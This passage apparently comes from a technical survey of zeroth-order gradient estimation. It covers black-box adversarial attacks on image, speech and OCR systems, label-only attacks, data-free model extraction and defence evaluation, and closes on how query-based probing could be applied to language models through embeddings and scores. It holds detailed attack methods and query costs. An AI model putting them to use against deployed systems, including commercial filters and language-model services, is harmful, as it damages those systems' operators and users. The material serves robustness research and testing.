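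- The three-query version keeps either the first slope or the correction, each half the time. It has to double whatever it keeps in order to stay unbiased, a factor that the published formula omits. On a linear score it then returns either twice the slope or nothing, which doubles the mean squared length of the estimate.
- The two-query version keeps one slope at a time, so $D(\mu_{k+1})/p_k$ and $D(\mu_k)/p_k$ no longer cancel. The paper gives a finite bound on its variance, but on a linear score with any slope at all the variance is infinite.
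- The one-query version is unbiased, but Ma and Huang prove that its variance can be infinite.

In Ma and Huang's experiments, the three-query version had a lower error than three standard estimators on two test losses in 16 to 4,096 dimensions. When they fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, the three- and four-query versions reduced the training loss faster than standard estimators for the same number of evaluations. They used the same step size for all the methods, taking it from earlier work without tuning it, so the comparison may partly reflect how well that step size suited each method.

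Any independent noise in the scores makes the estimator's variance infinite when averaged over all $k$. With halved scales, $k$ equals 10 about once in a thousand draws, and the estimator then amplifies the error in a score roughly a million times more than an ordinary slope at $\mu_1$ does. Ma and Huang assume exact scores and warn that small scales amplify noise.

When a language model always picks the most probable token, the score is flat almost everywhere, so an unbiased estimator of its gradient averages zero. Unbiasedness is undesirable here because the useful signal comes from the smoothing that the construction removes.

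### Earlier steps and neighbouring pixels

Knowing roughly where the gradient points helps more than any change in the shape of the probes. Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom and Aleksander Madry argued this for attacks on image classifiers in *Prior Convictions* (2018), using two kinds of prior knowledge. First, the gradient changes little from one step to the next, so the previous estimate is a good starting point. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so a probe can move a whole block of pixels together. With 4 × 4 blocks, a 224 × 224 colour image has 9,408 adjustable numbers instead of 150,528.

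Neither idea transfers easily to prompts. Reusing estimates helps over many steps, but Saglam and Kalogerias usually take one or two. The numbers in a token embedding also have no natural neighbours.

### Gradients from a surrogate model

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes the prior from a surrogate model to attack image classifiers that return only the winning label. A label has no useful slope, so the attack measures how far one must move from the original image in a given direction before the label changes, and searches for the direction in which this distance is shortest.

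Measuring the distance takes a binary search with many queries. An existing method, Sign-OPT, saves most of them by asking only whether the distance grows or shrinks when the direction changes slightly. One query settles this: go the old distance in the new direction and check whether the label is still correct. If it is, the boundary lies farther away. With $N$ orthogonal directions, Ma and colleagues show that the mean squared cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is

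$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{2}{\pi}(N-1)+1\right].$$

Exact slopes would give a squared cosine of $N/n$, so the signs alone retain about 64% of it. Since an exact slope takes several queries and a sign takes one, signs give a higher squared cosine for the same number of queries.

The surrogate supplies one more direction, the gradient of its own distance function. Ma and colleagues tried two ways of using it. Prior-Sign-OPT treats it like any other direction and measures only a sign. Prior-OPT combines the signed random directions into one vector, then uses binary searches to measure the actual slopes along that vector and along the surrogate's gradient. If $\alpha$ is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the true one, the mean squared cosine for Prior-OPT is

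$$\alpha^2 + \frac{1-\alpha^2}{n-1}\left[\frac{2}{\pi}(N-2)+1\right].$$

Even a poor surrogate helps in high dimensions. With 50 directions and $\alpha = 0.2$, adding the surrogate raises the typical cosine from 0.10 to 0.22 for a 32 × 32 colour image and from 0.015 to 0.20 for a 224 × 224 one. The gain is greater for the larger image because random directions are nearly useless there, while the surrogate is equally good for both.

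A prior can hurt if the method gives it the wrong weight. Prior-Sign-OPT gives the surrogate's gradient the same weight as each random direction. In 3,072 dimensions with 200 directions, this does worse than using no prior if $\alpha$ is below 0.014, because the surrogate wastes a query, or above 0.61, because the 199 random directions outweigh a good guess. Prior-OPT makes full use of a good surrogate by measuring the actual slope along the surrogate's gradient and weighting that direction accordingly. But a useless surrogate still takes the place of a random direction, so Prior-OPT also does slightly worse than using no prior if $\alpha$ is below about 0.014.

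In practice, Prior-OPT sometimes did worse than Sign-OPT. The table shows attacks on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. ConViT is also a vision transformer, while ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which is built quite differently. The figures are average distances from the original image over 1,000 images, so lower is better. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

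| Surrogate | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 5,000 | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sign-OPT) | 51.1 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 42.8 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT | 26.5 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 12.7 |

The mismatched surrogate helped at first but hurt later, probably because the formula gives the accuracy of one estimate but not the number of queries it takes, and every step needs extra binary searches whether or not the prior is good. In targeted attacks, a direction that leads to the desired class in the target model may lead to a different class in the surrogate, so Ma and colleagues have to aim the surrogate at a substitute class.

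The gains were large when the surrogate resembled the target. Against Inception-v4, a convolutional network, one convolutional surrogate cut the distance reached after 10,000 queries from 8.8 to 4.0. Against Swin, a vision transformer, the convolutional ResNet-50 alone reduced it only from 9.9 to 9.6, but adding ConViT, another vision transformer, brought it down to 4.9.

### Searching a smaller space

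Fine-tuning methods that confine their probes to a subspace also depend on prior knowledge, because the subspace has to contain much of the gradient. If it has $k$ dimensions and contains a fraction $\rho^2$ of the gradient's squared length, the typical cosine is

$$\cos \approx \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{N+k+1}} .$$

With eight probes on the 126-token prompt, restricting the search to a 1,000-dimensional subspace that contains half of the gradient's squared length raises the cosine from 0.0039 to 0.063, a 16-fold improvement. But a random subspace contains only a fraction $k/n$ of the squared length on average, which leaves the cosine at 0.0039. Restricting the search therefore improves the estimate only if the subspace captures more of the gradient than a random one would.

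A wrong subspace also caps the cosine at $\rho$, however many probes one uses, and the optimiser stops making progress once the remaining gradient lies outside the subspace. *Wanda-Guided Sparse Perturbations for Efficient Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026), for example, uses calibration data to select a fixed set of a model's weights and perturbs only those. The number of selected weights then replaces $n$ in the variance, but the estimate contains no information about the other weights.

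Mi and colleagues re-estimate their subspace every few steps so that a poor estimate isn't permanent. They also apply the alignment idea inside the subspace, where it is more likely to help because the dimension is small. Besides the savings in training iterations, they report up to 12% higher accuracy on text-generation tasks and up to 70% fewer GPU hours than other zeroth-order methods. The re-estimation uses ordinary probes in the full space, so the quality of the subspace still depends on the number of probes and the full dimension.

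### Probes shaped by a layer's inputs

When the numbers to adjust are a network's weights, running the network shows which changes can affect its output. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, so a change to the weights that is perpendicular to all the inputs in the current batch doesn't alter the layer's output. A query that tests only such a change is wasted. In a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and a batch of 128 examples, weight changes along at least 3,968 of the 4,096 independent input directions have no effect on the layer's output.

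Hübotter and colleagues build their probes from this fact. Let the columns of $A$ be the layer's inputs, one for each example, and let $C = AA^{\top}$. They draw a random matrix $R$ and perturb the weights by a multiple of

$$R\,C^{\kappa/2}.$$

With $\kappa = 0$ this is an ordinary random probe. As $\kappa$ grows, the probe concentrates on directions where the inputs are large, and in the limit it follows only the strongest one. The estimates scatter less but become biased, because their average is proportional to the gradient multiplied by $C^{\kappa}$. Since $C$ is known, one can undo this multiplication, but doing so may amplify noise in directions that the probes barely covered.

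They trained a small fully connected network to recognise clothing and a small convolutional network to recognise objects. In every setting, accuracy with $\kappa = 1$ was 3.5 to 15 percentage points higher than with ordinary weight perturbation. Node perturbation, an older method that adds noise to a layer's outputs instead of its weights, did as well as the new method on the fully connected network. On the convolutional network, the new method was more accurate than node perturbation by 6 points with one probe per step and by 10 points with 32.

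This technique needs the layer's activations, so it does not work when we can only query the model. It also relies on the way inputs multiply weights, and does not help in choosing how to perturb the input itself.

### Dividing queries between examples

Training usually averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and some examples give noisier estimates than others. If one query on example $j$ gives an estimate with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and the example receives $A_j$ queries, the total variance is proportional to $\sum_j \sigma_j^2/A_j$. For a fixed total number of queries, this is smallest when $A_j$ is proportional to $\sigma_j$.

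Suppose two examples have standard deviations of 1 and 3. Splitting 40 queries equally between them gives a total variance of $1/20 + 9/20 = 0.5$. Giving them 10 and 30 queries instead reduces it by 20%, to $1/10 + 9/30 = 0.4$. If both examples are equally noisy, an unequal split doesn't reduce the variance.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FLOPS*, did this by spending a few queries on each example to estimate its variance. They then fitted a four-parameter rule that divides the remaining queries according to each example's loss and its similarity to other examples. They tested this by fine-tuning a vision transformer on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes. At the same query budget, uneven allocation raised accuracy from 55.6% to 60.8% with central differences, and from 57.3% to 65.8% with an estimator that perturbs a layer's outputs. Backpropagation reached 80.5%.

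They also tuned prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, treating it as a black box. Uneven allocation raised ImageNet accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2% with central differences. A handwritten prompt scored 57.9%.

The same principle can apply to the layers of a network. *Universally Empowering Zeroth-Order Optimization via Adaptive Layer-wise Sampling* (2026) perturbs layers with larger estimated gradients more often and proves that the variance still grows in proportion to the dimension.

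*GRZO* (2026) instead gives each example in a batch its own probe. Storing a separate weight perturbation for each example would take too much memory, so *GRZO* draws one shared matrix $U$ for each layer and flips the signs of its rows and columns differently for each example. Flipping the signs of the layer's inputs and outputs has the same effect, so one multiplication by $U$ serves the whole batch. Two runs of the model then give as many nearly independent directions as there are examples.

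Steering a single prompt involves only one example, so there is nothing to divide. Giving each copy of the prompt its own probe is already easy because the perturbation is part of the input. Both ideas become relevant when one set of adjustable embeddings must work for many prompts.

| Method | Extra assumption | Queries per step | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs or sphere | None | $N+1$ | Relative squared error $(n-1)/N$ instead of $(n+1)/N$ |
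| Orthogonal probes | $N$ no larger than $n$ | $N+1$ | Cosine $\sqrt{N/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{N/(N+n+1)}$ |
| Aligned probes (Ma and Huang) | Sparse gradient and a usable guess | $N+1$, half of the probes for the guess | Lower training loss on OPT-1.3B |
| Unbiased estimator (Ma and Huang) | Smooth objective, exact scores | Up to 4 per probe | Faster drop in training loss on OPT-1.3B at equal queries |
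| Surrogate gradient (Ma and colleagues) | Access to a similar model's gradients | One per random direction, plus binary searches | Distance on Inception-v4 cut from 8.8 to 4.0 |
| Re-estimated subspace (Mi and colleagues) | A few directions contain most of the gradient | 2 per probe, plus periodic re-estimation | Up to 81% fewer training iterations |
| Probes shaped by inputs (Hübotter and colleagues) | Access to activations | $N+1$ for each layer | 3.5 to 15 points over ordinary weight probes |
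| Uneven allocation (Ren and colleagues) | Many examples with unequal noise | Same total as equal allocation | ImageNet accuracy up from 55.6% to 60.8% |

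## Attacks on image, speech and document systems

The method suits image classifiers well because pixels can change by tiny amounts and the confidence in each class can serve as the score. It can also be used on speech and document systems, since a sound recording is a list of numbers and a scanned page is an image. Most published work on these systems is about making them fail, either to attack them or to test how well they withstand attacks.

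An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The definition needs a limit on the alteration, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by swapping the picture for a different one. The most common limit applies to each number separately:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

With pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical limit of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ lets each pixel change by up to about 13 of its 256 brightness levels. Other attacks limit the length of the change, $\|x' - x\|_2$, which permits large changes to a few pixels.

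If any wrong answer will do, the attacker can lower the margin

$$\Phi(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x),$$

where $f_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class. The margin is positive while the classifier is right, and the attack succeeds once it drops below zero. After each step, the attacker clips every pixel back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value.

### From single pixels to Gaussian probes

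In 2017, attackers who could only query a classifier usually trained a surrogate model to imitate it, computed an adversarial example for the surrogate, and hoped that the example would also fool the original. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) instead estimated the gradient from the classifier's own confidences. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images, its targeted attacks succeeded about 97% of the time, compared with 5% to 11% for targeted attacks through a surrogate, even though the surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

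Chen and colleagues' method measures the slope for one pixel value at a time. Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs into 1,000 classes, takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, so a full gradient by central differences would take 536,406 queries. Each iteration instead picked 128 coordinates, measured their slopes and updated only those. Chen and colleagues also reduced the dimension by optimising a 32 × 32 pattern and enlarging it to the size of the photograph.

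Limited to 1,500 iterations, or about 384,000 queries, this attack fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs. Its alterations were about three times as large as those of a strong attack that used the true gradient. Chen and colleagues ran a harder test on one of the photographs that had resisted, a bagel that the network recognised with 97% confidence. This time the attack had to make the network answer "grand piano". They enlarged the pattern in stages and used more queries on the regions where earlier changes had been largest. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and it failed without the staged enlargement.

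In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) estimated gradients with Gaussian probes instead of changing one pixel at a time. Each step used 50 queries, in 25 central-difference pairs, with a probe scale of 0.001. They then moved every pixel up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of its estimated slope. They tested the attack against Inception-v3 on 1,000 images, with a randomly chosen target class for each image and a limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel. It succeeded on 99.2% of the images. The median was 11,550 queries, or 231 steps, which is about 2% of the queries needed to estimate a single gradient coordinate by coordinate.

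The success is surprising because the gradient estimates must be poor. With 25 probes in 268,203 dimensions, the typical cosine with the true gradient is 0.0097, and keeping only the signs reduces it to about 0.0077. But the limit on each pixel allows a large total change. Changing every pixel by 0.05 produces a change of length 26, whereas the attack with true gradients in Chen and colleagues' tests needed an average length of only 0.37 to produce some wrong answer. One step of Ilyas and colleagues' attack changes each pixel by 0.01 and has a length of 5.2, of which about 0.04 is along the gradient. If the gradient kept its direction and clipping removed nothing, nine or ten such steps would cover 0.37. Forcing a particular wrong answer takes a larger change, but the limit leaves room for a great deal of movement perpendicular to the gradient.

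Ilyas and colleagues report that their attack needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks, but the comparison is loose because the attacks limit changes to the image in different ways. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) compared the approaches under equal conditions, attacking ResNet-50 for up to 300 steps and recording its remaining accuracy. ZOO ran without its dimension reduction and targeting of important regions.

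| Slopes measured per step | Random-sign probes | Gaussian probes | One coordinate at a time (ZOO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Random signs and Gaussian probes do equally well, as the variance formulas predict for high dimensions. The descent bound also predicts about the same progress per query for coordinate steps, but it ignores the limit on each pixel. If the network takes the usual 224 × 224 images, 300 steps of 256 coordinates reach at most about half of the 150,528 pixel values. A random probe changes all of them at every step, which is probably why it makes better use of the per-pixel limit.

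### When the system returns less

Commercial services often hide most of their scores. Ilyas and colleagues therefore tested two more restricted settings, again on Inception-v3 with a limit of 0.05:

| What a query returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

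If the service reports a score only for its top class, an attacker who wants a photograph of something else classified as "dog" can't see the score for "dog". The attack therefore starts from a picture of a dog. It alternates between moving that picture as close to the original photograph as it can while "dog" remains the top class, and using probes to raise the probability of "dog" again.

When a model returns only a label and no probability, a single output gives no slope. Ilyas and colleagues smoothed the label into a graded score by adding small random noise to the image 50 times and counting how often the model still returned the target label. Each score takes 50 queries, and the attack took 54 times as many queries as the version that uses the top probability.

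They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a varying number of labels with confidence scores that don't behave like probabilities. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced a picture that looks like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The test covered one image, with a limit of 0.1 per pixel. Another company charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries to its image filter at the time. At that rate, the median attack with full probabilities would cost about $22 and the median label-only attack about $6,500.

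Later label-only attacks put their probes where labels are most informative. Near an ordinary image, all small probes return the same label. At the decision boundary, where the label is about to change, they return a mixture. The attack in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and uses a binary search towards the original to find a point $x_t$ on the boundary. It then draws random directions $u_i$ of length 1 and averages them:

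$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(x_t + \delta u_i)\,u_i ,$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ for a wrong label and $-1$ for the correct one. The average points into the region of wrong labels. A step in that direction makes room for another binary search towards the original, which ends at a closer boundary point.

*PopSkipJump* (2021), which extends this attack to classifiers whose labels are partly random, gives the settings. If $D$ is the current distance from the original image, the probes have length $\delta = D/n$, the step has length $D/\sqrt t$, and the number of probes grows with $\sqrt t$. For a 32 × 32 colour image, a probe therefore covers only 1/3,072 of the distance to the original. The boundary is nearly flat over the small region that such short probes test, but they only work if the binary search has come within $\delta$ of the boundary.

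Like Sign-OPT, RayS searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest, but it doesn't estimate a gradient. Ma and colleagues note that it starts with coarse changes of direction and moves to finer ones.

*Back in Black* (2021) collects results for both kinds of attack on handwritten digits, with changes limited to 0.3 per pixel. HopSkipJump succeeded on 91.2% of the digits with an average of 162 queries, and RayS succeeded on all of them with 107. Digits are an easy case, and 0.3 is a large change. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that label-only attacks generally need thousands of queries, while the strongest attacks that use scores can succeed with a few dozen.

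### Random search without a gradient

One of those strong attacks, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), does not estimate a gradient. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes, one pixel wide, in which each colour channel is either $\varepsilon$ above or $\varepsilon$ below its original value. For each later query, it picks a square at a random position and randomly resets each colour channel there to $\varepsilon$ above or below the original value. It keeps the change if the margin falls and discards it otherwise. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule.

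The table gives the average number of queries used by successful attacks, with the percentage of attacks that failed in brackets. The attacks targeted 1,000 photographs, and any wrong answer counted as a success. Bandits, the attack from *Prior Convictions*, uses earlier steps and neighbouring pixels to improve its gradient estimate. SignHunter estimates only the sign of each gradient component.

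| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

Part of the advantage comes from the shape of the changes. These networks begin with small square filters that slide over the image, and Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of altered pixels, a square fully covers the most filter positions. When they instead altered scattered pixels with independent colours, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. When they also replaced the stripes with random noise, the average was 393. This last version uses no knowledge of images, yet it never failed and needed little more than half as many queries as Bandits.

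Random search's remaining advantage probably comes from how each attack uses its queries. A probe of scale 0.001 is far too small to fool the classifier, so an attack that estimates gradients makes 50 measurements before it tries a change that could succeed. Every query of a random search tests a full-size change that may fool the classifier. Random search does use some information about slopes, since a square that lowers the margin reveals one downhill direction, but it gets only one bit from each comparison and never combines several into a gradient estimate.

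On VGG-16, the median number of queries was 1, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks. Fooling an undefended classifier is therefore weak evidence of a good gradient estimate, unless the same experiment also includes an arbitrary pattern of equal strength for comparison.

Later comparisons support random search, with qualifications. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, ran 29 query-based attacks on the same sets of images and models. Among attacks that use model scores, Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best gradient estimator. Attacks that combine queries with a surrogate's gradients did better than either. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) tested a different optimiser, which also needed fewer queries and succeeded more often when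 it searched over squares. This suggests that much of the gain comes from the choice of search space.

Gradient estimates are more clearly useful when the alteration has to be small. Square Attack makes nearly the maximum permitted change from the first query. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) instead minimises the total change while forcing the classifier to output its least likely class. It uses ten Gaussian probes per step, weights the high-scoring ones much more heavily, and shrinks the probe scale as the attack proceeds. On 100 ImageNet photographs, it succeeded on 78% within 3,000 steps, or about 30,000 queries. An ordinary Gaussian-smoothing method succeeded on 80%, but its alterations were five times as large.

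The same paper compares two versions of the attack that differ only in whether the probe scale shrinks or stays fixed. On ImageNet, the success rate was 80% with a shrinking scale and 61% with a fixed one. Large probes helped to find a promising region, and small ones then located a good point within it.

### Testing defences that hide the gradient

Developers use the same attacks to test their own models. A defence can appear to work because it removes the useful gradient, a problem known as gradient masking. Attacks that rely on backpropagation then fail, even though adversarial examples still exist. Rounding pixel values is enough to mask the gradient, because the rounding function has zero slope almost everywhere. A probe of finite size can move pixels to different rounded values and measure the resulting change in score.

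Uesato and colleagues re-examined several published defences, whose original evaluations had mostly used adversarial examples made for the undefended network. They ran up to 100 steps with 8,192 random-sign probes per step, using as many as 1.6 million queries per image, because they cared more about a reliable test than about saving queries.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Stronger attack |
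|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the image | 15% | 0% | Probes |
| PixelDefend | 75% | 10% | Probes |
| Denoising network | 75% | 0% | True gradient |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | 1% | True gradient |

PixelDefend uses a generative model to make each image look more like the training images before classifying it. Backpropagating through this long process yields vanishingly small gradients, but random probes can estimate the gradient from the classifier's output alone. Uesato and colleagues tested this attack on only 100 images because it required so much computation.

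The last two defences were broken without probes. They had held only because nobody had attacked the complete system. The denoising network is an ordinary differentiable function, so backpropagating through the denoiser and classifier together was enough. For random resizing, the attack averaged the true gradient over the random choices.

A network trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training) kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack with true gradients and 51% under one with probes. The probes succeeded where the gradient attack had failed on only 0.2% of images, which suggests that the network's robustness didn't come from obscured gradients. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) also uses random-sign probes to check a new architecture for obscured gradients.

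Probes can also make a model look more robust than it is, because, like true gradients, they find no slope when the score is flat over a region wider than the probes. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier that had been adversarially trained with a per-pixel limit on changes, but they limited the total length of the change to 2.0 instead. The classifier's accuracy was 80.1% against Bandits, which estimates gradients, and 59.8% against an attack using true gradients with 100 random restarts. Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%. Estimated gradients would therefore have led an evaluator to overrate this classifier more than backpropagation would.

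An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, so evaluators combine several attacks that fail for different reasons. AutoAttack, a 2020 ensemble used in many evaluations of defences, includes Square Attack as its gradient-free attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes gradient-free testing as the standard way to expose defences that only obscure gradients. Uesato and colleagues advise evaluators to attack the whole system, including any preprocessing, and to ask in advance whether the chosen attack would find adversarial examples if they existed.

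### Copying a model through its answers

Probes can also help an attacker who has no suitable images to copy a model. In data-free model extraction, a generator network turns random numbers into images, which the attacker sends to the victim model. The attacker trains a copy to give the same answers as the victim. The generator learns to produce images for which the two models give different answers, so that the copy keeps getting examples it can learn from.

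Training the copy requires only the victim's answers. Training the generator requires the gradient of the disagreement with respect to each image, and part of that gradient runs through the victim. Probes supply an estimate $\hat g$, and ordinary backpropagation carries it the rest of the way:

$$\nabla_\theta \approx J_G^{\top}\,\hat g ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights and $J_G$ for the table of slopes of the image with respect to those weights. With one probe on a 32 × 32 colour image, $\hat g$ has a typical cosine of only 0.018 with the true gradient. The errors are independent from image to image, however, and the generator averages over many images.

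The attack still needs many queries. Suppose each round trains the generator on 256 images, with one forward difference each, and then trains the copy on 1,280 images. Each round takes 512 + 1,280 = 1,792 queries, so 10,000 rounds take about 18 million, mostly to train the copy. Measuring each pixel separately would take 786,688 queries for a single generator update.

### Speech and scanned pages

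Audio systems are similar targets. Three seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second contain 48,000 numbers, fewer than a large photograph. A speaker-recognition system computes a similarity score between a recording and a stored voice. If the system reveals this score, an attacker can use it in place of a classifier's confidence. Here too, attackers can use simpler searches instead of gradient estimates. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) mentions targeted attacks on audio systems that used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the most successful candidates.

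Systems that return text are harder to attack because they provide no score. Sun and colleagues, in a study from August 2026, attacked DeepSeek-OCR, an open-weight model that reads an image of a page and writes out its text. They treated it as a service that accepts an image and returns only a string. Their scorer compares the string $b$ from the altered page with the string $a$ from the original:

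$$\rho(a, b) = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|},$$

where $M$ is the total length of the matching passages and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the strings. Identical strings score 1 and completely different ones score 0. To garble the text, the attack lowers $\rho$. To make the model write a chosen text, it raises the similarity to that text instead.

At each step, the attack uses four Gaussian probes with central differences, then updates the page with the Adam optimiser, which scales the update separately for each pixel. It then clips every pixel to the valid brightness range and to within $\varepsilon$ of the original, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in the main setting. It clips the probes in the same way before sending them. Twenty steps of nine queries, plus one for the original page, make at most 181 queries per page.

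Every query is rounded to 256 brightness levels and compressed as a JPEG, so very small probes would usually disappear. Sun and colleagues planned to choose the probe scale by testing values from 0.0001 to 4 brightness levels.

In the pilot, the attack failed on all nine English pages because it never reduced similarity to the required 0.05 or less. On the Chinese pages, where the aim was to change specific fields, the output didn't change.

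The most striking failures came from demonstration pages that Sun and colleagues exclude from their counts. On one page, the model fell into a loop, and its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters while the similarity fell to 0.057. Some of that fall is due to length alone, since the similarity would have been only 0.44 even if the longer output had contained the entire original text. On another page, the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters, but the attack's target phrase never appeared.

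Sun and colleagues stress that the number of queries per step doesn't depend on image size. But for a colour page of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, a gradient estimate from four probes typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.001 with the true gradient.

The step size makes this worse. Adam's first step moves nearly every pixel by the full learning rate of 0.03, almost the entire limit of 0.031, in a direction estimated from four probes. After that, clipping also removes most of the outward half of each probe, although the estimator still divides by the full distance. With so few steps, the attack is close to trying a few strong noise patterns and keeping the best.

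Only a comparison with unoptimised noise could show whether the estimated gradient contributed anything. Sun and colleagues plan to run one, and to test blurring, JPEG compression and repeated queries on the unaltered page, but they had not finished these tests when they published. The looping on that page may therefore be a response to strong noise in general.

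## Language models: what can be perturbed and what can be scored

Most language-model services take and return text, whereas an image classifier takes and returns numbers. Gaussian noise can't be added directly to text, and a text output has to be converted to a number before it can be used as a score.

### Getting a probe into the model

Tokens are discrete, so a Gaussian probe cannot be added directly to a text prompt. The token embeddings are the first values in a language model that can change by small amounts.

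Rounding each perturbed embedding to the nearest real token would turn the probe into ordinary text, but a short calculation shows why this fails. Suppose another token lies at distance $D$ from the original, and add Gaussian noise of scale $\mu$ to every coordinate. Only the noise along the line between the two tokens affects which one is nearer, and that component has standard deviation $\mu$ in any number of dimensions. The other token therefore ends up nearer with probability

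$$P\left(z > \frac{D}{2\mu}\right),$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian number. Now let all the other tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000 lie at the same distance $D$. At $\mu = 0.1D$, fewer than 4% of the tokens in a prompt change, even though the noise in 4,096 dimensions is more than six times as long as $D$. At $\mu = 0.2D$, most of them change, and to more or less arbitrary tokens. Rounding thus returns either nearly the same prompt or gibberish, with very little in between. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, note that early attacks did optimise embeddings and then convert them to text by rules of thumb. This worked on small models but not reliably on large ones.

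The alternative is to feed in the perturbed embeddings directly, which people can do with open-weight models on their own machines. vLLM, a widely used program for running such models, accepts a table of embeddings in place of text. The operator has to switch this option on, and vLLM's documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs* advises doing so only for trusted users, because a table of the wrong shape may crash the program. Commercial services don't offer the option. For example, the interface described in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* accepts text, images and audio.

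An attack that uses queries can still need more than query access. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) perturbs an image and a question together, but it perturbs the question in the embedding space of the model's text encoder, so the text half of the attack would not work through a text box. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a similar aim but replaces a single word, on the grounds that a text perturbation can't be learned the way an image perturbation can.

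Another workaround puts an open model in front of the closed one. In InstructZero, a method that *DRO-InstructZero* (2025) builds on, a short vector $p$ passes through a fixed random matrix and becomes part of the input to an open model $g$. That model writes an instruction in ordinary words, and the closed model $f$ carries it out. The objective is then

$$\Phi(p) = h(f(g(p))),$$

whose input is continuous although the closed service only ever receives text. InstructZero chooses each new $p$ by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the scores so far, and doesn't estimate a gradient. Random probes would also be possible here, but $g$ still turns $p$ into discrete text, so the score still jumps.

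Images and sound offer a more direct way to change a language model's continuous input. A vision-language model converts a picture into vectors that its language model processes alongside the text embeddings, so changing the pixels changes those vectors through a public interface.

### Getting a number out

Four kinds of score are in common use, and a fifth is tempting but works badly:

| Score | What the service has to return | Main weakness |
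|---|---|---|
| Probability of a chosen text | Log-probabilities of chosen tokens | Many services withhold them |
| A classifier's rating of the reply | Text | No change in the reply, no change in the score |
| Similarity of the reply to a target text | Text | No change in the reply, no change in the score |
| The model's stated comparison of two inputs | Text | One bit per query, and the model may refuse |
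| The model's stated confidence | Text | Only a few distinct values |

Token probabilities suit probing best because they change smoothly with a continuous input and avoid the noise of random decoding, but they have become harder to get. Hayase and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for text supplied in the prompt around September 2023. They reconstructed the missing values from other features of the interface, until a further change in March 2024 made that much more expensive. According to an error message a user quoted in a later thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Users can no longer switch off reasoning in GPT-6.1 Sol, so it returns no log-probabilities if that restriction still applies. Anthropic's interface for Claude doesn't return them either, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues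 (2025) note in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*.

A separate classifier avoids this problem because the experimenter runs it on the reply, as in the moderation example, but it can add its own noise. Hayase and colleagues sent one fixed text to OpenAI's moderation service 1,000 times, and its highest category score averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.0004. The experimenter learns almost nothing from a probe that changes the score by less than this standard deviation.

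### Random probes over pixels

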